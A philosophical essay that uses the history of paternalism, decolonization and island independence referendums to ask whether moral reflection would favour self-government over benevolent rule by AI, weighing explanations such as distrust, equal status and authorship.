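# The historical decline of paternalism as evidence about where moral reflection leads

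## The argument from history and four explanations of it

Paternalism is deciding for other people, without their consent, on the ground that it is for their own good. Two centuries ago it was respectable in government and the professions. European officials claimed to rule their colonies for the benefit of the inhabitants. Men with property claimed to speak in politics for men without it, and husbands for their wives. Doctors kept bad diagnoses from their patients, and guardians decided where disabled adults would live. Large numbers of colonized people, workers, women, patients and disabled people came to reject these arrangements, many of which have since lost their standing in law and public opinion.

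This history bears on a question about the future. If AI systems learn to govern better than people do, would people have good reason to let them? Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, answers yes for most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous essayist expects that AI systems could become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and quick enough to make decisions that human institutions would reach too late. An argument from history runs the other way:

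1. Several societies abandoned benevolent rule in several areas of life. (Benevolent rule is rule by others that aims at the good of the ruled, whether or not it achieves it.) The evidence comes from decolonization, the extension of the vote, informed consent in medicine and the disability rights movement. Territories that voted to stay under outside rule count against this step, as do forms of paternalism that survived or came back.
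2. The change came at least partly from moral reflection, and was more than a by-product of war, money or shifts in power. What matters here is the causes of each change, along with general arguments such as Michael Huemer's, that long-run convergence on liberal values is a sign of moral discovery.
3. Further reflection would continue in the same direction. Every case bears on this step, because it depends on why people rejected benevolent rule. The cases with comparatively good rulers bear on it most.
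4. So idealized reflection would favor self-government over good government by AI. This holds only if the reasons people had for rejecting human rulers apply to artificial ones as well.

Step 3 is the most open to objection. Peoples who overthrew selfish or incompetent rulers may not have objected to good government by outsiders, since they had never experienced it, just as a man who closes his account at a bank that robbed him may not object to banks in general.

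### Paternalism and its conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the conditions that philosophers usually start from. A person acts paternalistically when they interfere with someone else's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because they believe that doing so will improve that person's welfare or promote that person's interests, values or good. *Internal and External Paternalism* widens the account to include interference with someone's decision-making and acts that are merely indifferent to the person's values. The wider version suits medicine, where a doctor can influence a patient's decision just by withholding information.

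Two of these conditions need care when applied to history. If "only" is taken strictly, hardly any colonial government counts as paternalist, because nearly all of them also wanted revenue and strategic advantage. The encyclopedia raises the possibility that this condition is too strong. The looser term "benevolent rule" allows for mixed motives, but how far a given government aimed at its subjects' good at all is often disputed.

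An arrangement is not paternalistic if the person subject to it consents. A patient who asks her doctor to choose for her is not being treated paternalistically. The same is true of revocable delegation, in which a person lets another decide but keeps the power to take the decision back. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing decisions to AI to electing representatives, but the comparison holds only while voters can dismiss the AI.

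### Idealized reflection

Idealized reflection refers to what people would value if they were fully informed, reasoned well and had time to think. Bentham's Bulldog gives a case in which someone is about to drink a liquid without knowing that it contains poison. The fact that she would refuse it if she knew more is a reason for her to refuse it now. Applied to government, the relevant question is what people would prefer once they understood how rule by AI worked and had thought it through, rather than what they currently tell pollsters about AI. Nobody can test this directly, but the history of paternalism is a rough substitute, because large numbers of people lived under a form of rule, learned what it was like and argued about it for generations. Idealized reflection does not favor either answer in advance. Bentham's Bulldog appeals to it in support of handing decisions to AI, and the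 encyclopedia describes a family of views on which some paternalism, such as compulsory seat belts, is justified because everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that what an idealized version of a person would value gives an authoritative standard for what that person should value. He finds problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity in the view. Indeterminacy matters most here, because if different ways of reflecting lead the same person to different conclusions, there may be no single answer to what that person would prefer on reflection. Isaiah Berlin's 1958 Oxford lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, described a political danger as well. Philosophers such as Fichte held that in obeying a rational ruler we obey ourselves as we would be if we were rational, and Berlin traced the same reasoning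 through Victorian schoolmasters and colonial administrators to twentieth-century dictators. A ruler who claims to know what his subjects would want on reflection has an excuse for ignoring what they do want. A conclusion about idealized preferences is therefore evidence for people to consider when they decide, and it does not entitle anyone to impose the result on them.

### Why people might reject a good ruler

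Ruth is thirty-five and earns a decent salary. Her brother Daniel has arranged to receive it on her behalf. He pays her bills, invests what remains and gives her an allowance. He never asked her about this. He tells everyone he does it for her sake, but Ruth wants him to stop. One way to find out why is to fix the arrangement's faults one at a time and see whether she still objects.

Perhaps she thinks that Daniel takes some of the money for himself, or that he will stop paying her bills whenever it suits him. If so, an auditor and an enforceable contract would satisfy her. This is the distrust explanation, on which people rejected benevolent rule because the rulers served themselves or because nobody could hold them to their promises.

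Suppose the auditor finds no money missing, but Ruth still objects because Daniel puts her savings into a pension when she wants to open a bakery. The competence explanation holds that people rejected benevolent rule because rulers judged people's interests worse than the people themselves did. On this view, Ruth needs a manager who understands her better, but that would not resolve every objection of this kind. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on moral failures in AI systems that assist people, distinguishes two ways a helper can go wrong. A helper may misjudge what the person values, as when someone sets up an AI product that protects another person's safety by reducing her privacy, although she values privacy more. Or the helper may override a person who is acting on well-informed and considered values. Better information will correct Daniel if he believes that Ruth wants a pension.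 It won't help if he knows that she wants the bakery and has studied the risks but overrules her anyway, and her complaint is then no longer about his competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between weak paternalism, which corrects a person's choice of means, and strong paternalism, which overrides her ends. Forcing a seat belt on someone who prefers safety to convenience is weak paternalism, while forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair to safety is strong paternalism.

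Suppose now that Daniel is honest and shrewd, and invests in the bakery. Ruth's two other siblings run their own finances, and the whole family knows that only Ruth gets an allowance. On the equal-status explanation, people rejected benevolent rule because it marked them as inferior to their rulers. Berlin called paternalism "an insult to my conception of myself as a human being", and thought people want recognition so much that they sometimes prefer misrule by their own kind to good treatment by a remote superior. He offered this as an observation about the newly independent states of Asia and Africa, without survey or archival evidence. Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) develops a systematic theory from a similar idea. It explains objections to paternalism, among much else, by claims against inferiority, that is, claims that nobody should stand above or below anybody else. According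 to Wilson's review, also titled *The Pecking Order* (2024), such hierarchy consists of inequalities of power, authority or regard, which are less objectionable when they are brief, escapable or limited in scope, or when those subject to power have an equal opportunity to influence it. Ruth might therefore accept a manager if all her siblings had to use the same one, or if she could leave the arrangement.

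If she would still rather run her own affairs after all of these repairs, the remaining explanation is authorship, which means shaping one's own life or institutions. People who value authorship value it apart from how good the results are, so on this explanation they rejected benevolent rule because they want to govern themselves even where others would do it as well or better. Lovett and Zuehl's *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* takes the idea from philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that an autonomous person is "part author" of their life. Most people would rather choose a partner or a career than get one by lottery, and Lovett and Zuehl say this is not only because people choose better than chance. They add that a life can match someone's aims perfectly without that person having authored it. Authorship requires that her own choices helped cause the result, so Daniel cannot supply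 it by guessing her wishes correctly.

The step from Ruth to a whole people is harder. In a 1962 television interview, published by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, Berlin said that self-government puts the source of authority "in me – or in us". A voter among millions might reply that the outcome is not up to her at all, and some philosophers reject the idea of political authorship for that reason. Lovett and Zuehl answer that citizens are joint authors when state policy expresses intentions they share. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz 2015) similarly describes people as "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of the benefits.

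Equal status and authorship are easy to conflate. Berlin does so in a single sentence, describing the person whom paternalism insults as determined to live by his own purposes and, "above all", entitled to recognition from others. Lovett and Zuehl separate the two with a thought experiment in which a society replaces its legislature with an algorithm, created by a reliable deity, that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. Everyone is now equally powerless, so no citizen stands above another, but Lovett and Zuehl think the citizens have lost self-government. Others do not share the intuition. Lovett and Zuehl report that Kolodny sees only practical drawbacks in a closely related case, a rigid constitution written by people now dead. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, and points out that nobody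 demands a popular vote on which cancer treatments to develop. Because careful people's intuitions about the imaginary case differ, it is worth knowing what populations did under actual rulers.

The explanations have different consequences for AI. If distrust and lack of competence account for the whole record, the objection that brought down colonial governors and high-handed doctors would not apply to a trustworthy and competent AI. If authorship accounts for a good part of it, improving the AI would not remove the objection. The implication of equal status is unclear, because a machine that ruled everyone alike might not make anyone inferior. The explanations can also be true together. A colonial subject could believe that the governor was dishonest, incompetent and condescending, and also want self-government for its own sake, so a revolt alone is weak evidence of any particular motive.

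### Why the kind of case matters more than the number

Pointing to the large number of colonies, suffrage movements and patients' campaigns is a flawed way to argue, as a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that distrust and authorship are the only explanations available, and that each starts with a probability of 50%.

Exploitative rulers are likely to provoke revolt on either explanation. Suppose the chance of a revolt against them is 0.90 if distrust is the right explanation and 0.95 if authorship is. Each revolt then multiplies the odds in favor of authorship by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Four revolts bring the odds from even to (0.95/0.90)⁴, or about 1.24 to 1, which raises the probability of authorship from 50% to about 55%.

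Suppose instead that the rulers are honest and capable. If the distrust explanation is right, their subjects should mostly put up with them, so let the chance of revolt be 0.2. If the authorship explanation is right, let it be 0.8. A single case now changes the probability of each explanation a lot, whether or not the subjects revolt.

| Evidence, starting from 50% | Chance if distrust is right | Chance if authorship is right | Resulting probability of authorship |
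|---|---|---|---|
| Four revolts against exploitative rulers | 0.90 each | 0.95 each | about 55% |
| One revolt against good rulers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| No revolt against good rulers, one case | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |

On these figures, it would take 26 revolts against exploitative rulers to raise the probability of authorship as much as one revolt against good rulers does. A people that stayed content under good outside rule would be equally strong evidence against authorship.

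The arithmetic treats the cases as independent, but real cases seldom are. Anti-colonial movements borrowed arguments and tactics from one another, so the twentieth revolt adds less evidence than the formula implies. The arithmetic also assumes that an observer can tell good rulers from bad ones, although the rulers themselves produced much of the surviving record. And it leaves out the other two explanations. Subjects who resented being marked as inferior would also revolt against an honest and capable foreign governor, so the rise to 80% comes entirely from lowering the probability of the distrust explanation and doesn't help distinguish authorship from equal status. Distinguishing those two requires cases where the rule applies to everyone equally, as a seat-belt law does. Even that evidence is unclear, because voters who can repeal the law are still its joint authors in Lovett and Zuehl's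 sense.

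## Decolonization and the idea of a benevolent colonial ruler

Defenders of empire often described colonial rule as a trust. In law, a trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else, often a child, and hands it over when the child comes of age. The colonial power was cast as the trustee, and its subjects as beneficiaries who could not yet manage their own affairs. Trusteeship comes closest of all the European justifications for empire to a claim of benevolent rule.

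After the First World War, the victorious powers wrote the idea into international law. They governed the colonies they had taken from Germany and the Arab provinces they had taken from the Ottoman Empire as "mandates" under Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant. The Covenant described the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and their well-being as a "sacred trust of civilisation". A Permanent Mandates Commission required annual reports from the governing powers and investigated and publicized abuses. Stilz points out that its members were often former colonial administrators.

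She nonetheless thinks that the talk of improvement was more than rhetoric. Groups such as the British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society campaigned against lynching and forced labor in the colonies, but they did not ask whether Europeans should rule there. A French opponent of forced labor said in 1934 that he wanted to purify colonization because he believed it was just.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 extended the principle to every territory whose people had not yet attained "a full measure of self-government". Article 73 obliges the states administering them to develop self-government and to take account of the inhabitants' political aspirations. It sets no deadline, and in practice the administering states judged for themselves whether a people was ready. States that profited from ruling a territory had an obvious reason to judge its people unready.

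### Resolution 1514

In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a colony's unreadiness was no reason to delay its independence. The Soviet Union had proposed a declaration demanding rapid independence for all remaining colonies, but several governments feared that haste would bring chaos. Forty-three Asian and African states put forward a compromise, which the Assembly adopted on 14 December as Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples. The vote was 89 to none, with nine abstentions: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

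In the resolution, the Assembly declared that alien subjugation, domination and exploitation denied people their fundamental human rights. It called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of the dependent territories, in accordance with their freely expressed will. Under its third paragraph, inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The British government wanted a proper period of preparation first and pressed the United States to abstain. Zelma George, one of the American delegates, nevertheless led an ovation after the vote.

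"Pretext" and "never" suggest different objections. A pretext is a dishonest reason, so the word fits the distrust explanation, in which colonial powers used unreadiness as an excuse to stay. "Never" also covers honest cases, where a territory really did lack schools or trained officials. A government might have supported such a broad rule because it valued self-government above efficient administration, because it resented the suggestion that Africans and Asians were children, or because it thought nobody could trust a colonial power to say which cases were honest. The vote is good evidence that trusteeship had lost its public standing by 1960, since not even the colonial powers voted against the resolution. But delegations could have voted for it for any of these reasons, so the vote is poor evidence of why trusteeship had lost that standing.

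### What anticolonial leaders objected to

The writings of anticolonial leaders bear more directly on motive, and they differ a good deal. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian politician who sat in the British House of Commons from 1892 to 1895, argued that Britain was draining India of its wealth. Indian taxpayers paid the salaries and pensions of British officials, who took much of the money home, so Indians lost both the income and the posts. He collected these arguments in *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901). As the title suggests, he accused the British of falling short of standards they professed. This is the plainest form of the distrust explanation, and taken alone it does not rule out a reformed British government that employed Indians and spent Indian revenue in India. By 1906 Naoroji was calling for self-government, as one would expect if he had given up on Britain reforming itself.

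Mohandas Gandhi's *Hind Swaraj* (1909), roughly "Indian home rule", is a dialogue between an editor, who speaks for Gandhi, and an impatient reader. The reader wants to expel the British but keep the kind of state they had built. The editor answers that this would be English rule without the English. He understands swaraj as people's rule over themselves, which begins with self-discipline. A fairer division of the revenue would not have met this demand, and it sounds much more like a demand for authorship than Naoroji's accounting does.

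But the editor also tells the reader that by patriotism he means the welfare of the whole people. He would resist Indian princes who oppressed their subjects as firmly as he resisted the English, and if the English could secure the people's welfare, he would bow to them. Gandhi mainly opposed the modern civilization the British had brought to India, and an Indian government that preserved it would have disappointed him too. His book therefore does not straightforwardly claim that self-government is better than good government by others.

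In his 1942 "Quit India" speech, Gandhi treated colonial rule as a question of authority. He said that power "will belong to the people of India", who would decide whom to entrust with it. Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, cites the line as an example of nationalist argument. The line is compatible with Indians delegating power to someone else, as long as they chose to do so themselves.

Political theorists also disagree about the general pattern. In *The irrelevance of benevolence*, Chan and Bagg accept that some anticolonial and democratic movements sought self-rule for its own sake, but they argue that many also acted, perhaps mainly, because of poverty, inequality, repression, dispossession and cultural or actual genocide.

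Public writings like these are limited evidence of motive. Naoroji was trying to persuade British readers and had good reason to argue from premises they already accepted, so his silence about authorship in his work on the drain is only weak evidence that he did not value it. Leaders who demand self-government also expect to do some of the governing, and most of their followers left no record of what they wanted. The most informative passages are those in which a writer considers what complaint would remain if the rulers reformed. Gandhi did consider this, but such passages are probably uncommon, because a politician whose country is poor and occupied has little reason to discuss a hypothetical good viceroy.

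### Whether better government would have been enough

Philosophers have discussed the idea of a benevolent colonial ruler at length. Moore (2016) observes in *Justice and Colonialism* that almost everyone now agrees that colonialism was deeply unjust, but that people disagree widely about which features made it so. Stilz compares three accounts of why decolonization was morally required. She asks what justified independence rather than what moved people to fight for it, but each account has a counterpart among the explanations of why they fought.

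On the instrumentalist account, colonial rule had to end because it governed unjustly. Stilz draws this account from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who holds that a state is legitimate if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights by means that respect those rights, and that a people may claim self-determination only as a remedy for grave and persistent injustice. The theory easily explains what was wrong with the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold of Belgium, whose officials took families hostage to make men collect rubber, and where up to half the population died. But if a reformed colonial government protected human rights reasonably well, an instrumentalist would have no objection to it. The distrust and competence explanations have the same implication. Stilz believes that most people would still object, because they want to help make their institutions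 and not only live under them. She admits that a committed instrumentalist may simply deny this.

On the democratic account, colonial rule was wrong because it denied people the vote. Stilz concentrates on the argument that excluding people from the vote brands them as inferior or gives their interests less weight, so this account is related to the equal-status explanation. She tests it with an invented case in which France overthrows the Libyan dictator Qaddafi in 2011, annexes the country as it annexed Algeria in 1830, governs it justly and gives every Libyan the same rights as French citizens. No Libyan would be a second-class citizen. Each Libyan's vote would have a minuscule effect on the result, but that is true in any large democracy, such as Germany or the United States. Stilz thinks the Libyans would still have a claim to their own state.

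To answer the objection that the annexation itself was undemocratic, she adds a prior referendum held across France and Libya together, in which the far more numerous French carry the vote. Every individual has had a say, but the annexation still seems objectionable because Libya had no separate say. The demand for a separate Libyan vote relies on a claim that Libyans have as a group. An equal right to vote cannot establish that claim, because it doesn't determine which group a person votes in.

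Stilz prefers an associative account, on which colonial rule had to end because the colonized could not affirm the institutions imposed on them. On this account, a state rules a population legitimately when it protects basic rights, including security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions, and when most citizens actually affirm their cooperation in sustaining it. They must see paying taxes, obeying the law and so on as parts of something they do together. She gives the example of a university department that chooses its own staff. If the dean overruled her colleagues' decision, she would feel disrespected even if the dean appointed the candidate she had wanted.

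This is close to authorship, but it gives the colonized a weaker claim than Resolution 1514 does. Stilz would let foreign rule continue for a time if a people could not yet sustain institutions that protected basic rights, provided that an impartial international body, not the colonizer, made that judgment. The Assembly's "never" allows no such exception. On her account, the case for restoring independence also lapses if people come to affirm a government that began by conquering them, as she thinks happened in Hawaii.

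### Ireland and Algeria

The Libyan case is invented, but Stilz also gives two real examples of peoples who could vote in the state that ruled them and still wanted to leave. Ireland sent members to the House of Commons from the Act of Union in 1801 until independence in 1922. France extended full citizenship and the vote to all adult men and women in Algeria in the 1950s. If colonial rule were wrong only because it denied people the vote, it would be hard to see why either people had a claim to a separate state, yet popular opinion at the time regarded both causes as just.

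In neither case can we separate a desire for authorship from a desire for good government. Catholics, who were most of the Irish population, could not sit in Parliament until 1829. In the 1840s a famine killed about a million people while Ireland was governed from London. From the 1880s most Irish members of Parliament wanted home rule, and British majorities defeated it in 1886 and 1893. An Irish voter who cared only about good government could reasonably have concluded that London would not provide it.

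The evidence from Algeria is even weaker. For more than a century after the conquest, most Muslim Algerians lacked full citizenship. France's two-college electoral system of 1947 gave the European minority as many seats in the Algerian Assembly as the Muslim majority. France introduced equal voting in 1958, four years into a war of independence, so Muslim Algerians had good reason to ask whether the offer of equality would outlast the war.

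Stilz acknowledges this history, calling such cases "warranted" failures of legitimacy. She compares them to a marriage in which the husband, a former alcoholic, is now sober, loving and sincerely sorry, but his wife may still reasonably want to leave. The comparison explains why reforms came too late, but it doesn't support the authorship explanation, because the wife objects to this husband and what he did, and may have nothing against marriage itself. One would likewise expect Irish and Algerian alienation whether people valued self-government for its own sake or had simply learned not to trust Britain and France. The two cases do show that a late grant of votes and reforms did not win a conquered people's loyalty.

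A population with equal rights and no memory of conquest would better test whether people want self-government whatever its results. Stilz mentions Scotland and Quebec, which have large separatist movements but, in her view, no significant legacy of oppression. In 2014 about 45 percent of Scottish voters chose independence, and some of them may have wanted self-government for its own sake. But Stilz traces both movements partly to distinctive political priorities, and a voter who expects an independent parliament to pass better laws is judging independence by its results.

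### Is there a wrong in colonial rule as such?

Without a clean historical case, much depends on how people react to imaginary ones. Valentini's *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* gives a reason to discount those reactions. In her example, Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking the Canadians and governs reasonably justly. Canadians keep their civil liberties and an equal right to take part in decisions, but many people still feel that something has gone wrong. Valentini suggests that this feeling may be a "false positive". Real takeovers are likely to be violent and predatory, so a rule against all takeovers is good policy, and people who have learned the rule apply it even to a peaceful example. If she is right, objections to the benevolent colonizer come from a well-founded distrust of actual colonizers and are not evidence that people value authorship.

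Valentini's main target is Ypi, who argued in 2013 that even benign colonialism is wrong because it denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". On Ypi's view, an association can deny people these terms because one side imposed it or because of how it makes decisions afterwards. Valentini asks whose will the colonizer disregards. If it is the will of each individual, then every government commits the same wrong, because few people have ever consented to the state they live in, and even the best-run democracy contains anarchists and outvoted minorities.

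Colonialism might instead wrong the colonized people as a collective agent with a will of its own. On this view, taking over a tyranny without its consent would be wrong even if its subjects welcomed the change. Valentini finds this unacceptable because she thinks groups matter morally only insofar as they serve the legitimate interests of individuals. One could limit the view to reasonably just collectives, such as Canada. But many colonized societies probably were not reasonably just, and she says their colonizers weren't either, so the limited view would not explain what was wrong with colonialism. Ypi had resisted this restriction, arguing that people who have no representation in their own country do not therefore have to enter another country's association on terms that others set. Valentini thinks this argument brings back the demand for individual consent, with all its difficulties.

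Valentini allows that a peaceful Swedish takeover might damage two interests. One is authorship, the interest in being a maker of one's institutions, an idea she credits to Stilz. The other is an interest in not being disrespected by people who break accepted norms, as a visitor to Britain does by jumping a queue. On either view, the takeover of a reasonably just state would be wrong. She concludes that such a wrong would have little to do with most actual colonies, where racism, violence and exploitation are enough to explain what was wrong.

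Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, replies that the colonizer wrongs both the group and its members, because the members have an interest in deciding together. For example, he and his wife decide together how to raise their children. If an outsider overrode their decision, the outsider would wrong him even by imposing the upbringing he himself had favored. Members of a political community can have the same interest in deciding jointly, even when they individually dislike the decision. But Renzo adds that people with no commitment to deciding together would not suffer this particular wrong.

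Renzo then uses two conditions to distinguish colonial rule from annexation. A community meets the agency condition when its members cooperate through institutions well enough to act as a group. It meets the authorship condition when the group's decisions come only from its own members. An annexed people loses its separate institutions and no longer acts as a group, so Renzo compares it to someone in a coma. A colonized people still has institutions, pays taxes and obeys officials, but the metropole, the state that governs the colony, makes the group's decisions or has a large share in making them. Renzo compares it to someone acting under hypnosis. By this test, the Libyans in Stilz's example are annexed rather than colonized.

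Renzo's analysis covers indirect rule, in which the colonizing country governs through local leaders. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania), set up a system of local authorities under traditional leaders, saying he wanted a form of government that people understood and would begin to take part in. Renzo thinks this hope was unrealistic, whether or not Cameron was sincere. But he argues that the system would have wronged the people of Tanganyika even if it had worked exactly as Cameron hoped, because the British would still have had authority over their decisions. He thinks this is true even though local tyrants had often denied people a say before the colonizers came, just as a second hypnotist who takes over from the first also wrongs the person under his control.

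This answer to the charge of a false positive is incomplete. Renzo relies on the intuition that a benign colonial power, like a kind slaveholder, would still do wrong. Valentini had already proposed an explanation of that intuition, and repeating the intuition does not refute the explanation. The example of the parents is better evidence, because nobody has met a benevolent colonizer, but many people have resented well-meant interference in their families by relatives or officials, even when the results were good. Their resentment can't be a habit carried over from dealing with predators. It is less clear whether it extends from a family to a nation of millions. Renzo also concedes that the victims may not care much whether a foreign power or a domestic tyrant shuts them out of government, so his distinction could be sound as moral philosophy and still have played no part in why people rebelled.

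### The assumption of incapacity

Other philosophers locate the wrong of colonialism in how colonizers regarded their subjects. Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, argue that colonizers treated the colonized as incapable of managing their own affairs, like children or mentally incompetent adults. They call this the "nonautonomy assumption," or the inferior status assumption. In their view, it made the other great wrongs of colonialism easier to commit, above all severe economic injustice and practices of humiliation. They consider it more basic than the loss of collective self-government because it denies that people can run even their own lives. Buchanan's earlier theory supplied Stilz's instrumentalist account, so his emphasis has moved from bad government toward the equal-status explanation. *On Relational Injustice* defends a similar view, that historical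 colonialism was wrong because of the relation it created, even if its benefits had outweighed its harms.

Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, makes two objections. The first is that Agrawal and Buchanan change the subject. Stilz, Renzo and Ypi ask whether colonialism would be wrong "per se", that is, without the killing, enslavement and theft, so their answers are not flawed for leaving out the gravest wrongs of actual colonialism.

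His second objection is that some terrible cases of colonialism began without a belief that the colonized were incapable. James I's charter for Virginia described the inhabitants as "Infidels and Savages", but it let the colonists issue coins for trading with them, which suggests that he expected them to bargain rationally. France invaded Algeria on the pretext that the ruler of Algiers had struck the French consul, which would have been less of an insult coming from someone childlike. In Korea, the Japanese colonial government treated Koreans as potential citizens and clashed with Japanese settlers who disliked this. Weltman concludes that this attitude cannot be the fundamental wrong, because it was missing from such typical and awful cases.

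These examples count against Agrawal and Buchanan as a theory of all colonialism, but they are weaker evidence against it as a theory of paternalism. A king who wants a fifth of the gold and silver does not need to believe that the people living above it are incompetent, but a trustee must believe something of the kind, since the trust exists because the beneficiary supposedly cannot manage alone. Wherever colonial governments justified themselves as the League Covenant did, they relied partly on the assumption that the colonized were incapable, and the colonized had grounds to resent that assumption however well the trustee behaved. The best colonial evidence for the equal-status explanation therefore comes from mandates and "civilizing" missions.

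### Imagined benevolence and actual motives

Chan and Bagg object to the practice of imagining benevolent colonizers. Philosophers usually introduce such figures to show that self-government has value apart from its results, because a defense that appeals only to results would fail if a foreign ruler produced the same ones. Chan and Bagg reply that the link between colonial rule and abuse is historically robust, so a defense of self-government based on that link is not fragile. They argue that a defense that doesn't appeal to results is also contingent, since it relies on values such as individual autonomy that people in some cultures may not share. They add that imagining benevolent colonizers draws attention away from the harm actual colonizers did and makes a concession to people who deny it. They compare this to granting the claims of "scientific racism" for the sake of argument to show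 that equality doesn't depend on whether those claims are true. Finally, they object that the practice treats many people's reasons for resisting colonial rule as mistaken, or at least as unworthy of philosophical attention.

A defender of the method can answer that it sets bad government aside only to find out whether anything else matters. Someone can ask whether Libyans would object to a just annexation and still believe that massacre and forced labor mattered far more. Stilz says that a claim to self-determination is strongest when a people suffers rights violations, lacks representation and feels alienated from its rulers all at once. She thinks the claim is weaker when there is only alienation, and may not justify imposing heavy burdens on others.

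This answer works for Stilz's question, which is what makes self-government valuable. It gives much less support to an argument that infers what people would want on reflection from what people rejected in the past. If a movement fought mainly to end hunger and the seizure of its land, showing that self-government is also valuable does not make that movement evidence that people prefer self-government to good rule by others. Chan and Bagg's remark about culture raises a further difficulty, because people who begin with different views of autonomy may reach different conclusions however carefully they reflect.

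Stilz accepts that the question is partly empirical. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a state to his relationship with a life insurance company. If most people felt as he did, she writes, a benevolent annexation should provoke no outcry, and objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker. But she expects most citizens would protest strongly. No empire has tested this cleanly, but several have asked the inhabitants of their remaining territories whether they wanted to leave.

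## Territories that voted against independence

Most people in the overseas territories that still belong to former colonial powers do not want independence. *This is who we are* (Prinsen, 2018) lists 21 island territories that had voted on independence by 2013 and finds that 19 of them voted against it, often by majorities above 90 percent. *A global comparison of non-sovereign island territories* (Ferdinand, Oostindie and Veenendaal, 2020) finds significant independence movements in only two or three of the 40 territories it compares. The last small island nation to become independent and join the United Nations was Palau, in 1994.

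These votes are the strongest evidence in the colonial record against the authorship explanation. The islanders knew outside rule from generations of experience, and most of them voted to keep their ties to the metropole. But the ballots often did not offer a choice between self-government and outside rule, and many of the territories already governed themselves in most matters.

### What the ballots offered

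Prinsen counts a vote for anything short of full independence as a vote against independence. For the Cocos Islands in 1984, he adds the votes for integration with Australia to the votes for free association, an arrangement in which a territory governs itself but keeps a tie to a larger state, which usually handles its defense. This is a reasonable way to measure whether islanders want a sovereign state, but if the question is whether they want to govern themselves, it counts some votes for self-government as votes against it.

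Tokelau is the clearest example. In 2007 this New Zealand territory of three atolls and about 1,400 people voted on whether to become self-governing in free association with New Zealand. The vote was 446 to 246 in favor, or 64 percent, which was 16 votes short of the required two-thirds. Independence was not on the ballot, and nearly two-thirds of the voters wanted more self-government than they had, but Prinsen's table lists Tokelau as 65 percent against independence.

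The Marshall Islands, Palau and the Federated States of Micronesia are also on his list. All three voted for compacts of free association with the United States (Palau in 1984, the other two in 1983) and are now members of the United Nations. The 96 percent against independence in the Marshall Islands comes from a second question, about what voters would want if the compact failed.

*Referendums in Small States and Territories* (Clegg, Baldacchino and Morris, 2025) and *Elite settlements in island territories* (Burgos-Rivera, 2023) show that several other results need qualifying.

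| Vote | Against independence (Prinsen) | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| New Caledonia, 1987 | 98% | The main independence coalition boycotted the vote |
| US Virgin Islands, 1993 | 95% | Turnout was below half, so the vote was invalid |
| Bermuda, 1995 | 74% | The opposition favored independence but boycotted the vote, which became a contest over the premier's future |
| Mayotte, 2009 | 95% | The vote concerned Mayotte's status within France |
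| Falkland Islands, 2013 | 100% | The government held the vote to reaffirm British status against Argentina's claim |

The Dutch Caribbean results are harder to dismiss. Between 2000 and 2005, 86 percent of voters in Sint Maarten, 95 percent in Curaçao and 99 percent in Bonaire, Saba and Sint Eustatius rejected independence, and later surveys found similar opposition. Aruba is one of Prinsen's two exceptions, with about 94 percent voting for independence in 1977. But Arubans probably wanted to separate from the other Dutch islands more than from the Netherlands, and they abandoned the plan in 1994. So Prinsen is right that few of these islanders want a sovereign state, even though his table overstates how many rejected self-government.

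The territories are also an unrepresentative sample. By the early 1980s most of the colonies that wanted to leave had left, and 17 of Prinsen's 21 votes came later. Bougainville, an autonomous region of Papua New Guinea, voted 97.7 percent for independence in 2019, but the final decision belongs to Papua New Guinea's parliament. Persico (2026), in *Bougainville sets out full three-stage proposal for independence by 2030*, reports that the country's ruling party has proposed a 15-year transition, on condition that Bougainville first raises at least 70 percent of its own budget for five years. In 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected tests of readiness like this one. Bougainville also had much less to lose than Bonaire, because Papua New Guinea is poor.

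### What staying is worth

Prinsen collected figures on metropoles' payments toward the public budgets of eight territories and associated states. Each year, these payments came to about US$11,800 per inhabitant in the three smallest Dutch islands, $10,300 in Wallis and Futuna, $6,100 in Saint Helena, $5,600 in New Caledonia and $800 in the Cook Islands. He thinks local taxes could not replace this money in many of these places. Islanders usually also have the metropole's passport, the right to live there, and its protection against invasion. But Bermuda stayed without budget support from London, which only three of Britain's fourteen overseas territories receive, so money from the metropole is not the whole explanation.

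Non-sovereign islands are also much richer than sovereign ones. The economist Geoff Bertram once thought that their political status was the cause. In *Sovereignty and Material Welfare in Small Island Jurisdictions*, he recalls his 2004 estimate that integration with a larger state added $5,600 to $7,500 to annual income per head, compared with independence. He reasoned that a small island with a rich patron gets more aid and easier migration, and does not have to pay for a complete national government. In the 1990s, non-sovereign islands received 36 times as much bilateral aid as comparable sovereign ones.

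Bertram has since withdrawn the claim that independence made islands poorer. If it had, he reasons in *Sovereignty, non-sovereignty, and economic development in small island economies* (2026), the two groups should have had similar incomes before decolonization and diverged afterwards. But the islands that are non-sovereign today were already at least twice as rich on average as the others in 1960, when decolonization of the small islands had barely begun. The two groups have grown at about the same rate since then, except for a period in the 1980s when the non-sovereign group grew faster.

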